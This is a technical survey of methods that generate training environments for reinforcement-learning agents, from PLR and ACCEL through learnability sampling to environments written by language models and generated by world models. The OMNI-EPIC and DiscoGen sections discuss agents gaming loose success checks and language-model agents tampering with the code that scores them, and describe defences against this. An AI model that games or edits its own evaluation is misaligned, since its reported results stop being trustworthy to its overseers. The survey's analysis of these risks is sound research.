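When all updates come from replayed levels, p is in effect 1 and the margin disappears. At equilibrium, the agent then has a minimax-regret policy, as the protagonist does in PAIRED's theorem. As with PAIRED, there is no proof that training reaches this equilibrium. The result also assumes that the curator finds the levels with the highest true regret. In practice, it has only an estimate of regret and can choose only from levels that the random generator has drawn.

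Agents trained with robust PLR in mazes with up to 25 blocks averaged 0.6 in the test mazes, on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.5 for the original PLR, 0.4 for random mazes and 0.2 for PAIRED. With up to 50 blocks, the advantage mostly disappeared because random mazes were complex enough for the agent to learn nearly everything it needed from them.

Jiang and colleagues point out that Dennis and colleagues limited their random mazes to 25 blocks, while PAIRED could place 50. When both could use 50 blocks, PAIRED did worse than random mazes, which weakens the original evidence for PAIRED.

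### From random tracks to Formula 1 circuits

The racing game in which PAIRED settled on very simple tracks was a clearer test of selection. The agent sees the track from above as a 96-by-96-pixel image and controls the steering, accelerator and brake. It earns 1,000 points for a full lap, spread evenly along the track, and loses 0.1 points per time step.

Jiang and colleagues trained ten agents with each method for 5 million steps, then tested them without further training on copies of 20 Formula 1 circuits. None of these circuits could have appeared in training, because the 12 points that define a training track are too few to describe them. For comparison, they tested AttentionAgent, the best earlier agent for this game, which had trained for 8.2 billion steps, but they had only one trained copy of it.

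| Method | Mean score on 20 circuits | Worst circuit | Best circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robust PLR | 534 | 228 | 712 |
| AttentionAgent | 477 | −192 | 835 |
| Original PLR | 408 | 84 | 588 |
| Domain randomisation | 341 | 115 | 484 |
| PAIRED with replay | 293 | 7 | 419 |
| PAIRED | 19 | −119 | 138 |

Robust PLR and domain randomisation drew their tracks from the same generator, so the difference between 341 and 534 comes from how Robust PLR selected tracks. It kept replaying the few random tracks that had many sharp turns. Robust PLR also beat the original PLR with half as many network updates.

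Adding replay to PAIRED raised its score from 19 to 293, still below the score for random tracks. Selecting levels can remove a generator's worst ones, but the agent still misses any good levels that the generator never makes.

Robust PLR had a higher average score than AttentionAgent, but AttentionAgent scored higher on ten of the 20 circuits. A few very bad results, such as −192 on the American circuit, lowered AttentionAgent's average. Robust PLR is designed to limit the worst case, and its worst result was better than any other method's. The physics and graphics were the same in training and testing, so the experiment tested only whether agents could handle new track shapes.

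### ACCEL: editing levels that already work

PLR can replay a useful level only after the random generator has produced it. Random mazes almost never contain several full walls with a single gap each, so even a perfect selection rule would rarely have one to choose. ACCEL, described in *Evolving Curricula with Regret-Based Environment Design* (Parker-Holder, Jiang et al., 2022), can build such a maze a few blocks at a time.

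ACCEL adds an editing step to robust PLR. After the agent trains on a replayed level, the program makes a few small random changes to that level. In mazes it makes five, each of which adds a block, removes one or moves the goal. The agent then attempts the edited maze without learning from it, and the program adds the maze to the buffer if its positive value loss is high enough. ACCEL normally starts from empty rooms.

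The method assumes that similar levels have similar regret, so a small change to a useful level often produces another useful one. Some edits make a maze trivial or seal off the goal, but those mazes get low scores and don't enter the buffer.

Parker-Holder and colleagues followed one maze through 63 generations of edits. They tested four saved versions of the agent on it, taken after 5,000, 10,000, 15,000 and 20,000 training updates. At generation 27, all four versions could solve the maze, and the least trained version had the highest positive value loss, meaning it had the most left to learn there. Generations 45 and 53 were progressively harder for that version. By generation 63, only the two most trained versions did well.

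Edits can also turn one maze into several that look alike from the starting position but need different routes. In the first maze of one such family, the agent could reach the goal by going up or left. In the second, the goal was on the left, and in the third, a block closed the path to the left. An agent that memorised "go left" would fail in the third maze, so agents have to learn to explore.

The researchers trained five agents with each method and tested them on 12 mazes, with 100 attempts per agent at each maze:

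| Method | Labyrinth | Maze | Mean of 12 test mazes |
|---|---|---|---|
| PAIRED | 45% | 2% | 39% |
| Domain randomisation | 45% | 43% | 62% |
| Robust PLR | 55% | 54% | 71% |
| ACCEL, starting from random mazes | 97% | 52% | 88% |
| ACCEL, starting from empty rooms | 86% | 72% | 90% |

Three of the 12 test mazes, including Labyrinth and Maze, were also used to choose the methods' settings, so they are a weak test. Leaving them out changes the results little. ACCEL starting from empty rooms averages 91% on the other nine mazes, and robust PLR averages 72%.

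The agents also had to solve mazes of 51 by 51 cells after training only on grids of 15 by 15. ACCEL agents succeeded in 53% of attempts and robust PLR agents in 25%, while the other methods failed. Successful agents roughly followed the wall on their left, a rule that works at any size as long as all the walls connect. On mazes of 101 by 101 cells, ACCEL's success rate fell to 8% and robust PLR's to 4%.

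A further experiment, with shorter training, isolated the effect of editing. Agents solved 79% of the test mazes when the program edited mazes at random, and 58% when it drew extra random mazes instead. They solved 74% when a trained network chose the edits, so here too a trained designer did no better than random changes.

### ACCEL on POET's obstacle courses

Parker-Holder and colleagues also tested ACCEL on the two-legged walker from the POET experiments. They averaged scores over six kinds of terrain, with about 300 being a complete solution. ACCEL averaged 203 when it started from easy terrain and 141 when it started from random terrain, compared with 103 for robust PLR and 61 for domain randomisation. Starting from easy terrain mattered much more for the walker than starting simple did in mazes, perhaps because most random terrain is too hard for an untrained agent, which may learn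 only to avoid falling.

ACCEL scored 236 on one of the six, a standard benchmark course with a mix of obstacles. An agent trained on that course alone for a billion steps scored 239. Direct training works on moderately difficult terrain like this, though it did not work on POET's hardest courses. The ACCEL agent, however, could also handle the other terrains.

ACCEL used far less computation than POET. It ran on a single graphics processor and used 2.07 billion simulated steps in the walker experiment. The ACCEL paper gives this as under 0.5% of POET's training experience in one place and under 0.05% in another. The first figure looks right. A POET run of 25,200 rounds, with 20 walkers, 512 trials per walker in each round and up to 2,000 steps per trial, takes at most 516 billion steps, not counting transfers. ACCEL's total is 0.4% of that.

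ACCEL makes this saving and produces one walker that copes moderately well with many courses, but it does not match POET's best walkers, which each master an individual course. On newly generated courses from POET's hardest class, ACCEL agents succeeded in 12% of attempts, compared with 1% for robust PLR. On six specific courses that POET had solved, the ACCEL agents' average success rates ranged from 0% to 12%. This second comparison puts ACCEL at a disadvantage, because each POET walker had practised on one fixed layout, while the ACCEL agents met a new layout with the same settings on every attempt.

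ACCEL's designers still have to define what counts as a small edit and supply a simple starting level. Descendants of a few levels can also take up most of the buffer. In a small grid game with lava, agents did worse when a larger share of the high-scoring levels descended from ten starting levels.

### Searching for the mistakes of a finished football team

The same cycle of editing, scoring and keeping levels can test an agent that has finished training. Samvelyan, Paglieri and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-Agent Diagnostics for Robustness via Illuminated Diversity*, applied it to TiZero, a team of programs that had trained for 45 days to play a football video game with 11 players a side. Each level sets the starting positions of the ball and the 20 outfield players. Their method, MADRID, searches for levels on which TiZero plays worse than another team would.

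A tester wants to find varied weaknesses rather than hundreds of versions of the same one. MADRID therefore uses an algorithm called MAP-Elites to store its results in a grid. MADRID divides the pitch into 160 cells according to where the ball starts, and each cell has a separate entry for each of 51 reference teams (48 earlier versions of TiZero and three opponents built into the game). Each of the 8,160 entries can hold one situation, the worst found so far for TiZero.

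At each step, the program picks a stored situation and moves the players and ball by small random amounts. From the new positions, the reference team plays against TiZero, and TiZero plays against a copy of itself. Play lasts at most 128 steps and ends with the first goal, which counts as 1 for the team that scores and −1 for the team that concedes. The estimated regret is

regret ≈ V(reference against TiZero) − V(TiZero against TiZero)

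where V is the average result over four repetitions. If the new situation has a higher regret than the one already in its entry, it replaces it.

The reference teams do the same job as PAIRED's antagonist, so a hopeless position produces no regret, and the estimate can be lower than the true regret. The teams don't need to be strong overall, because each only has to do better than TiZero in some situations.

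Luck can inflate the regret estimates, because the same shot can go in on one attempt and miss on the next. A search that keeps the highest of many four-game averages will keep some lucky ones. MADRID also moves players freely, so high regret does not indicate how often a real match would reach that position.

The search nevertheless found recognisable mistakes in situations where weaker teams did better. TiZero finished poorly near the opponent's goal, misjudged the offside rule and sometimes scored own goals. In the thesis *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds*, Samvelyan (2024, online December 2025) applies the same kind of search to language models to find varied prompts that lead them to give undesirable answers.

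## Retesting automatic curricula, from mazes to four-legged robots

Most of the evidence for PLR and ACCEL comes from their developers' experiments with mazes, simple games and a two-legged walker. Later studies tested whether the methods pick the levels they are meant to pick, and whether they keep their advantage on other tasks when every method gets the same amount of training.

### Scores that favour solved levels

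PLR and ACCEL rely on a score to choose which levels to keep. In *No Regrets*, Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues (2024) tested the usual scores in JaxNav, a simulation in which a wheeled robot crosses an 11-by-11-metre map to a goal without hitting anything. The robot senses walls only through a laser scanner with a range of 6 metres.

The researchers gathered 2,500 random levels on which a PLR-trained agent's success rates were spread evenly from 0 to 100%. On solvable levels, true regret falls as the success rate rises, so the levels the agent has mastered should score lowest. But the maximum Monte Carlo score, which compares the network's predictions with the agent's best result on the level, rose slightly with the success rate. Positive value loss was a little better at picking out levels the agent solved about half the time, but it was so noisy that many solved levels scored just as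 high.

Rutherford and colleagues suspect that poor predictions are the cause. A robot that senses only the nearest walls can't tell how long its route will be, so its network often predicts future reward incorrectly. Suppose the robot always reaches the goal and earns 4 points, but the network predicts 3. The maximum Monte Carlo score is then 1, although the regret is zero. If the robot has never solved a level, its best result there is low, so the score tends to be low too.

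The buffers therefore filled up with levels from which the agent had little left to learn:

| Method | Average success rate on stored levels | Average learnability (maximum 0.25) |
|---|---|---|
| PLR, positive value loss | 85% | 0.01 |
| PLR, maximum Monte Carlo | 84% | 0.02 |
| ACCEL, positive value loss | 94% | 0.01 |
| ACCEL, maximum Monte Carlo | 97% | 0.01 |
| Sampling for learnability | 59% | 0.22 |

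PLR replays its top-ranked levels most often, but the 50 highest-scoring levels had low learnability too.

### Sampling for learnability

Learnability, the measure in the last column, is p(1 − p), where p is the agent's success rate on a level. It is 0 when the agent always fails, 0.25 when p is 0.5, and 0.09 when p is 0.9. The factor p is the chance that an attempt gives the agent a success to learn from, and 1 − p is the room left for improvement, so their product roughly estimates the expected gain. Rutherford and colleagues took the definition from Tzannetos and colleagues, who showed that in two simple learning problems, choosing the level with the highest p(1 − p) gives the largest expected improvement at each step.

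Learnability and regret differ most on hard levels. A solvable level that the agent always fails has the highest possible regret but zero learnability. Selecting levels by learnability, like selecting them by positive value loss, therefore skips both impossible levels and solvable ones that are still too hard for the agent.

Rutherford and colleagues used this measure to build a training method called sampling for learnability (SFL). In JaxNav, the program pauses training after every 50 updates and runs the current agent on 5,000 new random levels. It keeps the 100 with the highest learnability, and the agent trains on those until the next pause.

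To compare methods, the researchers ran each trained agent on 10,000 random solvable levels, then ran it again on the levels where it did worst. The second run gives a fairer result because an agent fails some levels the first time only through bad luck.

With one robot in JaxNav, all the methods, including domain randomisation, had similar average success rates, but SFL did better on its worst levels. With four robots on the same map, the existing methods did not beat domain randomisation, while SFL outperformed them all. In mazes, most methods performed similarly on the hand-designed tests, and SFL was clearly ahead only on the worst random mazes. That advantage disappeared with half as many walls. SFL also beat domain randomisation and PLR in XLand-MiniGrid, a grid game with three million combinations of rules and goals.

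More tuning doesn't explain SFL's advantage. In JaxNav, the researchers used 60 tuning runs for SFL, 90 for PLR and 270 for ACCEL. SFL needs many extra attempts to measure p, but these took little time only because the simulator runs on a graphics processor and handles many levels in parallel. In the single-robot comparison, the researchers gave SFL fewer training updates so that its total computing time matched ACCEL's.

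They also checked whether regret itself was the problem. On levels known to be solvable, 1 − p is close to the true regret. Agents trained on the levels with the highest 1 − p matched SFL, which suggests that the problem was the poor estimates of regret. When the researchers also allowed unsolvable levels, this rule did badly because it favoured those levels.

SFL works only on tasks with a clear success or failure, and Rutherford and colleagues tested it only in environments where the same actions always have the same result. Like PLR, it depends on a random generator that produces useful levels often enough for SFL to find them.

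### Fourteen curricula on five robots

*Is It the Curriculum or Just the Easy Start?* (Gilewicz, Galus and Wojdas, 2026) compared fourteen curricula for training simulated four-legged robots to walk over rough ground. The robots were Unitree's Go1 and Go2, Google's Barkour, Boston Dynamics' Spot and W01-TEK, which was built at Wrocław University of Science and Technology. Each robot was trained with each curriculum from five random seeds, for a total of 350 runs. Every run used the same learning algorithm and lasted 300 million training steps for W01-TEK and 1 billion for the other robots. The walking policy received no information about the terrain ahead. An attempt succeeded if the robot stayed on its feet and ended far enough from its starting point, with the required distance scaled to the robot's size.

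Eight numbers define a level: the height and wavelength of bumps, the slope, the height and width of stairs, the width of gaps, and the height and size of blocks. A difficulty setting d, between 0 and 1, shrinks a random level θ towards flat ground:

θ_d = θ_flat + d × (θ − θ_flat)

For example, a level with 4 cm gaps has 1 cm gaps when d is 0.25.

The paper's title refers to a weakness in earlier comparisons. ACCEL usually starts from easy levels, while domain randomisation draws from the full range. If ACCEL performs better, the reason could be its selection and editing or just the easy levels. Gilewicz and colleagues therefore added two controls that don't depend on the agent's performance. Easy randomisation draws levels at d = 0.1 for the whole run, using the same generator that supplies ACCEL's new levels. Mixed randomisation draws a new value of d for each level.

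They also included a hand-designed curriculum that Rudin and colleagues introduced in 2021, now the usual choice for training legged robots. In the benchmark's version, each of 256 random terrains has eleven levels, from flat to full difficulty, and 32 copies of the robot practise on it at once. The terrain moves up one level if at least half of them succeed, and down one if they cover less than half the commanded distance on average. A terrain that passes the top level restarts at a random one. The curriculum adapts to the robot, but it has no buffer and does not estimate regret.

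### Easy levels explain much of the gain

Gilewicz and colleagues tested every robot on four sets of levels. Three contained random levels, at d = 0.25, d = 0.5 and full difficulty. The fourth was a held-out set of stairs, slopes, trenches, waves and blocks, each on its own. For each robot and set, they defined a top group containing the best method and every other method whose average was not significantly lower.

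No method was in the top group in all 20 comparisons. The terrain curriculum was there in 13 and ACCEL in 11. PAIRED was there once, and uniform domain randomisation and robust PLR never were. Average success rates on two of the robots show the pattern:

| Method | Go1, random levels (d = 0.25) | Go1, held-out terrain | Barkour, random levels (d = 0.25) | Barkour, held-out terrain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
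| Uniform randomisation | 34.9% | 30.2% | 20.9% | 22.3% |
| Easy randomisation | 61.6% | 38.6% | 59.5% | 28.3% |
| Mixed randomisation | 61.2% | 42.5% | 36.4% | 34.2% |
| Terrain curriculum | 62.3% | 45.8% | 60.1% | 42.8% |
| Robust PLR | 45.9% | 38.3% | 33.5% | 37.0% |
| SFL (adapted) | 45.1% | 40.5% | 31.1% | 45.2% |
| ACCEL | 53.7% | 45.1% | 54.7% | 38.3% |
| PAIRED | 28.9% | 37.3% | 23.0% | 27.1% |

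On Go1's random levels, switching from uniform to easy randomisation added almost 27 percentage points without any selection. ACCEL, which selects and edits levels, did worse than easy randomisation. This could be partly because levels at d = 0.25 resemble the easy training levels. At full difficulty, ACCEL solved 16.0% of levels, easy randomisation 13.2%, and uniform randomisation only 3.9%, even though uniform randomisation had trained the robots on exactly that kind of level. Full-difficulty training probably gave them too few successes to learn from.

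Adapting to the robot mattered more on held-out terrain. With Go1, the terrain curriculum and easy randomisation scored almost the same on random levels, but the terrain curriculum was 7 points ahead on held-out terrain. With Barkour, its lead on held-out terrain was 14 points. Mixed randomisation closed part of this gap just by including harder levels. There is also some direct evidence that selecting levels helps. Robust PLR and uniform randomisation draw from the same generator, and PLR did significantly better on random levels with Go1 and Barkour, though not with the other three robots.

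The benchmark's version of SFL is robust PLR with learnability as its score, so comparing the two shows the effect of the score. Learnability made little difference on the random levels in the table, but on Barkour's held-out terrain it raised success from 37.0% to 45.2%, the best result of any method. In a variant of ACCEL that lets edits make levels harder, switching to learnability raised success on Barkour's random levels from 51.1% to 59.9% but lowered it on W01-TEK's from 91.2% to 83.8%. Learnability is therefore not always the better score. In this benchmark, the network that predicts reward also receives a map of the ground ahead, so its predictions may be more reliable than in JaxNav.

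The choice of robot could reverse a result. PAIRED with two-way behaviour cloning had the highest average on every set of levels for Spot, yet it solved only 0.2% of Go2's random levels at d = 0.25. On Spot's random levels at the same difficulty, all fourteen methods scored between 14.1% and 17.9%, so the choice of curriculum made little difference there.

### Why the leader changed on held-out terrain

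On three robots, the method that did best on random levels at d = 0.25 was not the best on held-out terrain. On Go1, a variant of ACCEL that scores levels by recent improvement did best on the random levels, while the terrain curriculum did best on held-out terrain. The terrain curriculum did best on the random levels for both Go2 and Barkour, but on held-out terrain the best method was ACCEL for Go2 and SFL for Barkour.

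Tests on single obstacles suggest that the Barkour results depended on whether robots could cross gaps. A random level at d = 0.25 combines every type of obstacle at low strength, including gaps up to 1.5 cm wide. Only six of the fourteen methods produced robots that could cross even narrow gaps at least half the time. Those six each solved more than 50% of the random levels, and none of the other eight solved more than 37%.

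The held-out trenches are at least 5 cm wide, far wider than any of the Barkour robots could cross, so skill with narrow gaps helped little there. Robots trained with SFL could not cross gaps, but they could climb 4.4 cm stairs and 4.0 cm blocks, compared with 3.5 cm and 3.0 cm after easy randomisation. The held-out terrain rewarded this climbing ability, whereas the random levels favoured robots that could step over small gaps.

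The same explanation fits Go1 fairly well, but not Go2, which could not cross gaps under any curriculum. ACCEL's advantage on Go2 may come from stairs, since robots trained with ACCEL could walk down steps of 5.8 cm, while those trained with the terrain curriculum could manage only 3.4 cm. In each case, a ranking based only on random levels depends on which obstacles the generator combines and at what strength.

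### How far the robot results reach

All 350 runs used one learning algorithm with one group of settings, and both training and testing took place in simulation. The results therefore don't show which curriculum would work best on a physical robot or with another learner. The benchmark's versions of SFL and the terrain curriculum also differ from the originals.

The methods had the same limit on simulated steps but did not get the same amount of training. On Go1, ACCEL used about a fifth of its steps to score levels without training on them, while PAIRED's second agent doubled the amount of simulation without counting towards the limit. Performance on Go1 and Barkour was still improving when training ended, so a longer run might change the rankings. On Go1, even a robot that followed every command perfectly would cover the required distance only about 70% of the time, because some test commands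 tell it to turn. The best methods scored 61% to 64%, close to that maximum, which may hide differences between them.

Gilewicz and colleagues did not correct their significance tests for the number of comparisons. Comparing thirteen methods with the best one in 20 cases takes 260 tests. At the usual 5% threshold, chance would exclude a dozen or more methods from the top group if all were equally good. With five seeds, a poor method can also stay in the group if its results vary widely. On W01-TEK's random levels at d = 0.25, PAIRED with two-way cloning stayed in for this reason with an average of 70.3%, while easy randomisation was excluded with a more consistent average of 90.2%. The difference between 13 and 11 places is therefore weak evidence that the terrain curriculum is better than ACCEL. By average rank across the five robots, they tied on random levels at d = 0.25, and ACCEL was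 slightly ahead on held-out terrain. The evidence against uniform randomisation is much stronger, because that method came last by average rank on held-out terrain and trailed by a wide margin on several robots.

### New methods in 2026

The benchmark did not include several methods published in 2026, which researchers have so far tested mainly on the field's familiar small tasks. Yuan, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *PACE*, score a level by how much training on it changes the agent's network:

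score = ‖w_new − w_old‖² / α

Here w_old and w_new are the network's weights before and after a trial update, and α is the step size. If the update is one small step in the direction that improves the agent's result fastest, this score approximately equals the improvement. In practice, the program estimates that direction from a few attempts, and random error in the estimate also increases the score.

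PACE solved 96.4% of maze attempts and PLR, the next best method, solved 80.8%, averaged over the middle half of each method's results. PACE also came first in Craftax, a survival game with long-term goals, but the margins of error were wide and overlapped. Yuan and colleagues compared PACE mainly with domain randomisation, PLR and ACCEL, so it is unclear how it compares with SFL.

*Active Curriculum Refinement for Reinforcement Learning* (Liu and Chen, 2026) introduces PATH, which arranges levels in a graph that leads from easier to harder ones. The agent first follows random paths through the graph, moving on from each level once it has mastered it, and later concentrates on regions with high estimated regret. Liu and Chen tested PATH on mazes and the two-legged walker.

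Li, Tio and Varakantham (2026), in *Efficient Unsupervised Environment Design through Hierarchical Policy Representation Learning*, bring back a trained generator but give it more information than PAIRED does. Their method, SHED, describes the agent's policy by its scores on 10 to 15 fixed test levels. The generator uses these scores to choose the next level, and its reward is the total improvement across the test levels, minus a penalty for uneven improvement. A second model produces artificial training histories so that the generator needs fewer real ones. With only 50 levels per agent, SHED beat ACCEL, PAIRED and domain randomisation on a lunar-landing game, the two-legged walker and mazes. But training the generator first takes about 2,500 levels, so the method saves effort only when a developer needs to train many agents.

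## Environments written by language models and generated by video models

In every method so far, a person decided in advance what the generator could vary. For example, Gilewicz and colleagues compared robots trained on terrain described by eight numbers, and no setting of those numbers produces a seesaw. A developer can remove this limit by letting the generator write a program that builds the environment. The free parameter θ is then the program, and a level can contain anything the simulator can represent.

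Random changes worked well for POET and ACCEL, but they are much less useful when the environment is written as code. A random string of characters is almost never a working program, whereas a random arrangement of walls is still a maze. Small edits are also risky, since confusing units can turn a 30-centimetre step into a 30-metre cliff. Researchers have therefore used large language models to write and edit the code, because these models have learned from human code what a working program looks like.

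### Eurekaverse: obstacle courses written as code

*Eurekaverse* (Liang, Wang et al., 2024) used the language model GPT-4o to write obstacle courses for the Unitree Go1, a four-legged robot that weighs 12 kg and stands 40 cm high. The robot had to learn parkour, which meant climbing boxes, jumping gaps and crossing ramps it had never seen before.

Each course is a Python function. It takes a difficulty setting d between 0 and 1, and returns a grid of ground heights and the positions of eight goals that the robot must reach in order. The grid covers 12 by 4 metres in 5 cm squares. Each square has a single height, so tunnels and overhangs are impossible.

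In the prompt, Liang and colleagues give the robot's dimensions, ask for a course that tests one particular skill, and suggest dog parks, playgrounds and city streets as inspiration. They also include a worked example, a row of six platforms across a pit. The gaps between the platforms, in metres, are

gap = 0.1 + 0.7 × d

so the same code produces 10 cm gaps at the lowest difficulty and 80 cm gaps at the highest. The pit is a metre deep because the robot could otherwise jump down, walk along the bottom and climb out again, without learning to jump across.

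A checking program runs each function that GPT-4o writes. It rejects a course if the code crashes, if any point is 3 metres high or more, or if the height difference between goals reaches 0.8 metres, twice the robot's standing height. It also repairs simple faults, for example by moving goals outside the course back inside it. More than half of the courses passed. Common errors were heights in the wrong unit, positions outside the grid and calls to undefined functions.

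These checks mainly catch broken code. Neither height limit applies to the width of a gap, so a course with a three-metre gap could pass, although no Go1 could jump it. Eurekaverse limits the damage from such courses through the way it trains. Each round has three steps:

1. Eight copies of the agent train in parallel for 2,000 updates, each on its own ten courses. Every course comes in ten difficulties. A simulated robot moves up a difficulty if it reaches 80% of the goals, and down if it reaches fewer than 40%.
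2. The program tests all eight agents on every course generated so far and selects the best. Each copy in the next round starts from this agent with a 75% chance, and otherwise from the second best.
3. GPT-4o receives the code of the ten courses on which the best agent trained, along with statistics on the agent's performance. It writes a new version of each course, and repeats this eight times to supply all eight copies.

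An impossible course therefore affects only one copy of the agent at first. If it does serious harm, the program is unlikely to select that copy, and no later courses are based on it. A full run lasts five rounds and uses about 400 course programs. It took Liang and colleagues around 24 hours on eight graphics processors and cost about $15 in GPT-4o fees.

### Learnability as an instruction in words

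The prompt in step 3 instructs GPT-4o to make the course harder if the agent reached more than 80% of the goals and easier if it reached less than 20%. Otherwise, GPT-4o should keep the difficulty the same and change the obstacles.

This is similar to selecting levels by learnability, p(1 − p), but it measures progress along the course rather than complete successes. Suppose a robot always reaches the fourth goal and always falls before the fifth. Its success rate p is zero, so the learnability is also zero. Under the 80/20 rule, the same course has the right difficulty. This seems more sensible, since the robot earns reward along the way and has a clear next step to learn.

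Liang and colleagues trained agents with each method from three random seeds, then tested them in simulation on 20 other courses, each at ten difficulties. Agents trained on randomly placed ramps and boxes did not improve on these tests, even though a skilled robot could have crossed the obstacles. Eurekaverse agents reached nearly two more of the eight goals than agents trained on courses that Cheng and colleagues designed by hand, and did almost as well as agents trained directly on the test courses.

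When Liang and colleagues removed the feedback, giving GPT-4o no statistics and always asking it for harder courses, the agents improved for the first few rounds and then got worse. Agents that trained for the same number of steps on only the first round's courses, or only the last round's, also did worse.

An earlier version of Eurekaverse also replayed old courses on which the agent was improving quickly, much as PLR replays levels. Liang and colleagues removed this replay because it no longer helped after they tuned the rule that moves robots between difficulties. As with the terrain curriculum in the comparison of fourteen methods, much of the benefit came from a simple series of difficulty levels.

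### From the simulator to the physical robot

In simulation, the agent received exact ground heights around its feet. A physical robot doesn't have these measurements, so Liang and colleagues trained a second network to copy the agent using images from a depth camera. They also randomised friction, mass and motor strength, and added noise and delays to the camera, to prepare the second network for the sim-to-real gap.

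On the physical Go1, the network trained with Eurekaverse jumped gaps of up to 75 cm, longer than the robot's body, and climbed boxes more than 50 cm high. It also walked up a 30-degree ramp and climbed a whole staircase. In ten attempts at each difficulty on gaps, boxes and ramps, it generally did better than the network trained on hand-designed courses. The latter often tripped the motors' power protection, and on the ramp it damaged the robot, so the team stopped those trials.

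This is unusually good evidence for a generated curriculum, because nearly all results in this field come only from simulation. The comparison with human designers is less certain. Cheng and colleagues had used a different robot, the Unitree A1, whose motors produce about 40% more torque than the Go1's. Eurekaverse adapted its courses to a simulated Go1, which may explain some of its lead.

### OMNI-EPIC: when the model also writes the success check

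Eurekaverse uses the same reward on every course. In *OMNI-EPIC* (2024), Faldor, Cully and colleagues let the language model also write the task and the reward. The agent is a simulated R2D2 robot from *Star Wars* that can drive forwards and backwards, turn and jump.

The language model first reads a few similar tasks from an archive, including some that earlier agents failed, and proposes a new task in English. It then writes code for the world, the reward and a separate function that checks for success. If the code doesn't run, the model receives the error message and has up to five attempts to fix it. Next, a model compares the task with the most similar ones in the archive and discards it if it isn't interestingly different. If the task is kept, an agent trains on it, starting from the network that learned the most similar task. If the agent fails, the model can rewrite the reward or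 simplify the world. If the agent still fails after a fixed number of attempts, the task enters the archive as a failure.

The test of interest prevents repetitive tasks. Without it, a generator that looks only for learnable tasks can produce endless versions of kicking a ball into a goal from slightly different positions. Faldor and colleagues have a language model judge what is interesting, relying on what it has absorbed from human writing, because generators had exploited the formulas used in earlier attempts. In three long runs, which assumed that agents learned every task, the full system produced a significantly wider spread of tasks than versions without the archive or without the test of interest. In shorter runs with real training, it also produced more tasks that were both learned and interesting. This second measure is partly circular, because a language model also decides which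 tasks count as interesting.

In one of the shorter runs, agents learned 16 tasks and failed six, and the model discarded one as uninteresting. The failures influenced later proposals. For example, after an agent failed to push a box to a target on a moving platform, later platform tasks didn't involve pushing.

The count of how many of the 16 tasks the agents learned is only as reliable as the success checks. Faldor and colleagues asked 50 people to judge whether agents had completed their tasks, and the checks matched these judgements 72.7% of the time. When a check wrongly passes an agent, the error also affects later training, because new agents start from networks that passed.

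The code that Faldor and colleagues published for one task shows how a check can go wrong. The robot has to clear a building site by sorting 15 pieces of debris into three bins:

| Task description | What the code tests |
|---|---|
| Pick up each piece of debris | The robot has touched the piece |
| Place it in the correct bin | The piece has then touched the correct bin, which is a solid block |
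| Carry only one piece at a time | Nothing |
| Return to the start | The robot is within a metre of its starting point |

A robot could pass by nudging every piece against the side of the right block and driving back. R2D2 has no arm and couldn't do the task as described, so the task is solvable only because the check is loose. Faldor and colleagues argue that agents are less likely to exploit a success check than a reward, because they don't train on the check. But in this code the check uses the same "placed" markers that trigger the reward, so a shortcut that earns the reward also counts as success. The task comes from a long run in which no agents were trained, so there is no recorded case of an agent exploiting this flaw.

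A model given images of the robot could in principle detect such shortcuts. Faldor and colleagues tried this with the vision-language models of 2024, which take both images and text, and found them too inaccurate.

### Generated research tasks for language-model agents

Exploitation is a greater worry when the agent is a language model that can edit files, because it might change the program that scores it. *Procedural Generation of Algorithm Discovery Tasks in Machine Learning* (Goldie, Wang and colleagues, 2026) addresses this problem in DiscoGen, which generates research tasks for such agents. In one task, the agent has to invent a better way to train game-playing programs. It may rewrite the neural network and the loss function (the quantity training minimises), but the rest of the code stays fixed. It can experiment on a simulated four-legged walker and an Atari game, but its final score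 comes from two other environments that it never sees.

DiscoGen restores the fixed files before the final test, so an agent gains nothing by tampering with them. It also creates the code for the hidden test only after the agent has finished. The hidden test is useful even when no agent cheats, because the agents' algorithms often did worse on the hidden problems than on the ones the agents had practised on.

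DiscoGen goes back to parameters that people chose. For a research area with m replaceable parts, d datasets and b versions of the underlying code, the number of tasks is

N = 2 × 3 × b × (2^m − 1) × (3^d − 2^(d+1) + 1)

The 2 counts the choice between starting from working code and starting from empty functions, and the 3 counts the choice of scoring performance, speed or energy use. The first bracket counts the ways to choose at least one part for the agent to rewrite. The second counts the ways to assign each dataset to practice, testing or neither, with at least one for practice and one for testing. With six parts, four datasets and two versions, there are 37,800 tasks. DiscoGen as a whole offers about 100 billion, while earlier handwritten sets of research tasks contain between 7 and 75.

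DiscoGen avoids most of the broken environments that a code-writing model produces, because every part has a standard version that works. Many of its tasks are similar, though, since changing one dataset is enough to create a new task. More tasks still helped when Goldie and colleagues used randomly generated tasks to improve the instructions given to an agent. Instructions developed on a wider range of tasks worked better, including in areas of machine learning that the researchers had left out of development.

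That experiment amounts to domain randomisation, and Goldie and colleagues suggest adaptive curricula as a next step. SPADE, which estimates regret by giving a copy of the agent a hint, already trains language-model agents more selectively. Like learnability, its estimate favours tasks near the limit of the agent's ability, but SPADE can also select a task the agent always fails if the hint is enough to solve it.

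### Genie: worlds generated one frame at a time

A world model generates an environment without simulator code. *Genie 3* (Parker-Holder and Fruchter, 2025) describes a Google DeepMind model that turns a written prompt into a scene that a person or an agent can move through. The model generates 24 frames per second, each based on the prompt, the earlier frames and the latest action. While the scene is running, the user can also type in events such as a change in the weather or a new character.

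An ordinary simulator stores the position of every object, but Genie 3 has no explicit 3D map. When an agent turns back to a building it saw 40 seconds earlier, the model has to reproduce the building from earlier frames. Its visual memory extends back about a minute, and its worlds stay largely consistent for a few minutes. The public version, Google's Project Genie, stops after 60 seconds.

Google DeepMind tested whether agents could use these worlds by placing SIMA in them. It had already trained SIMA to follow instructions in 3D games and other virtual settings. In each world, SIMA received a goal and sent movement commands to Genie 3. Parker-Holder and Fruchter present this as a test of compatibility with future training and give no success rates. They list limits that matter for training: agents can perform only a narrow range of actions, Genie 3 doesn't reliably simulate interactions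 between several independent characters, and it doesn't reproduce real places with geographic accuracy.

Speed is another obstacle. At 24 frames per second, one copy of Genie 3 would take about 2.7 years to generate one frame for each step of ACCEL's walker experiment. Developers can run many copies at once, and an agent that already has basic skills needs less practice, but an ordinary simulator needs far less computation to train an agent from scratch.

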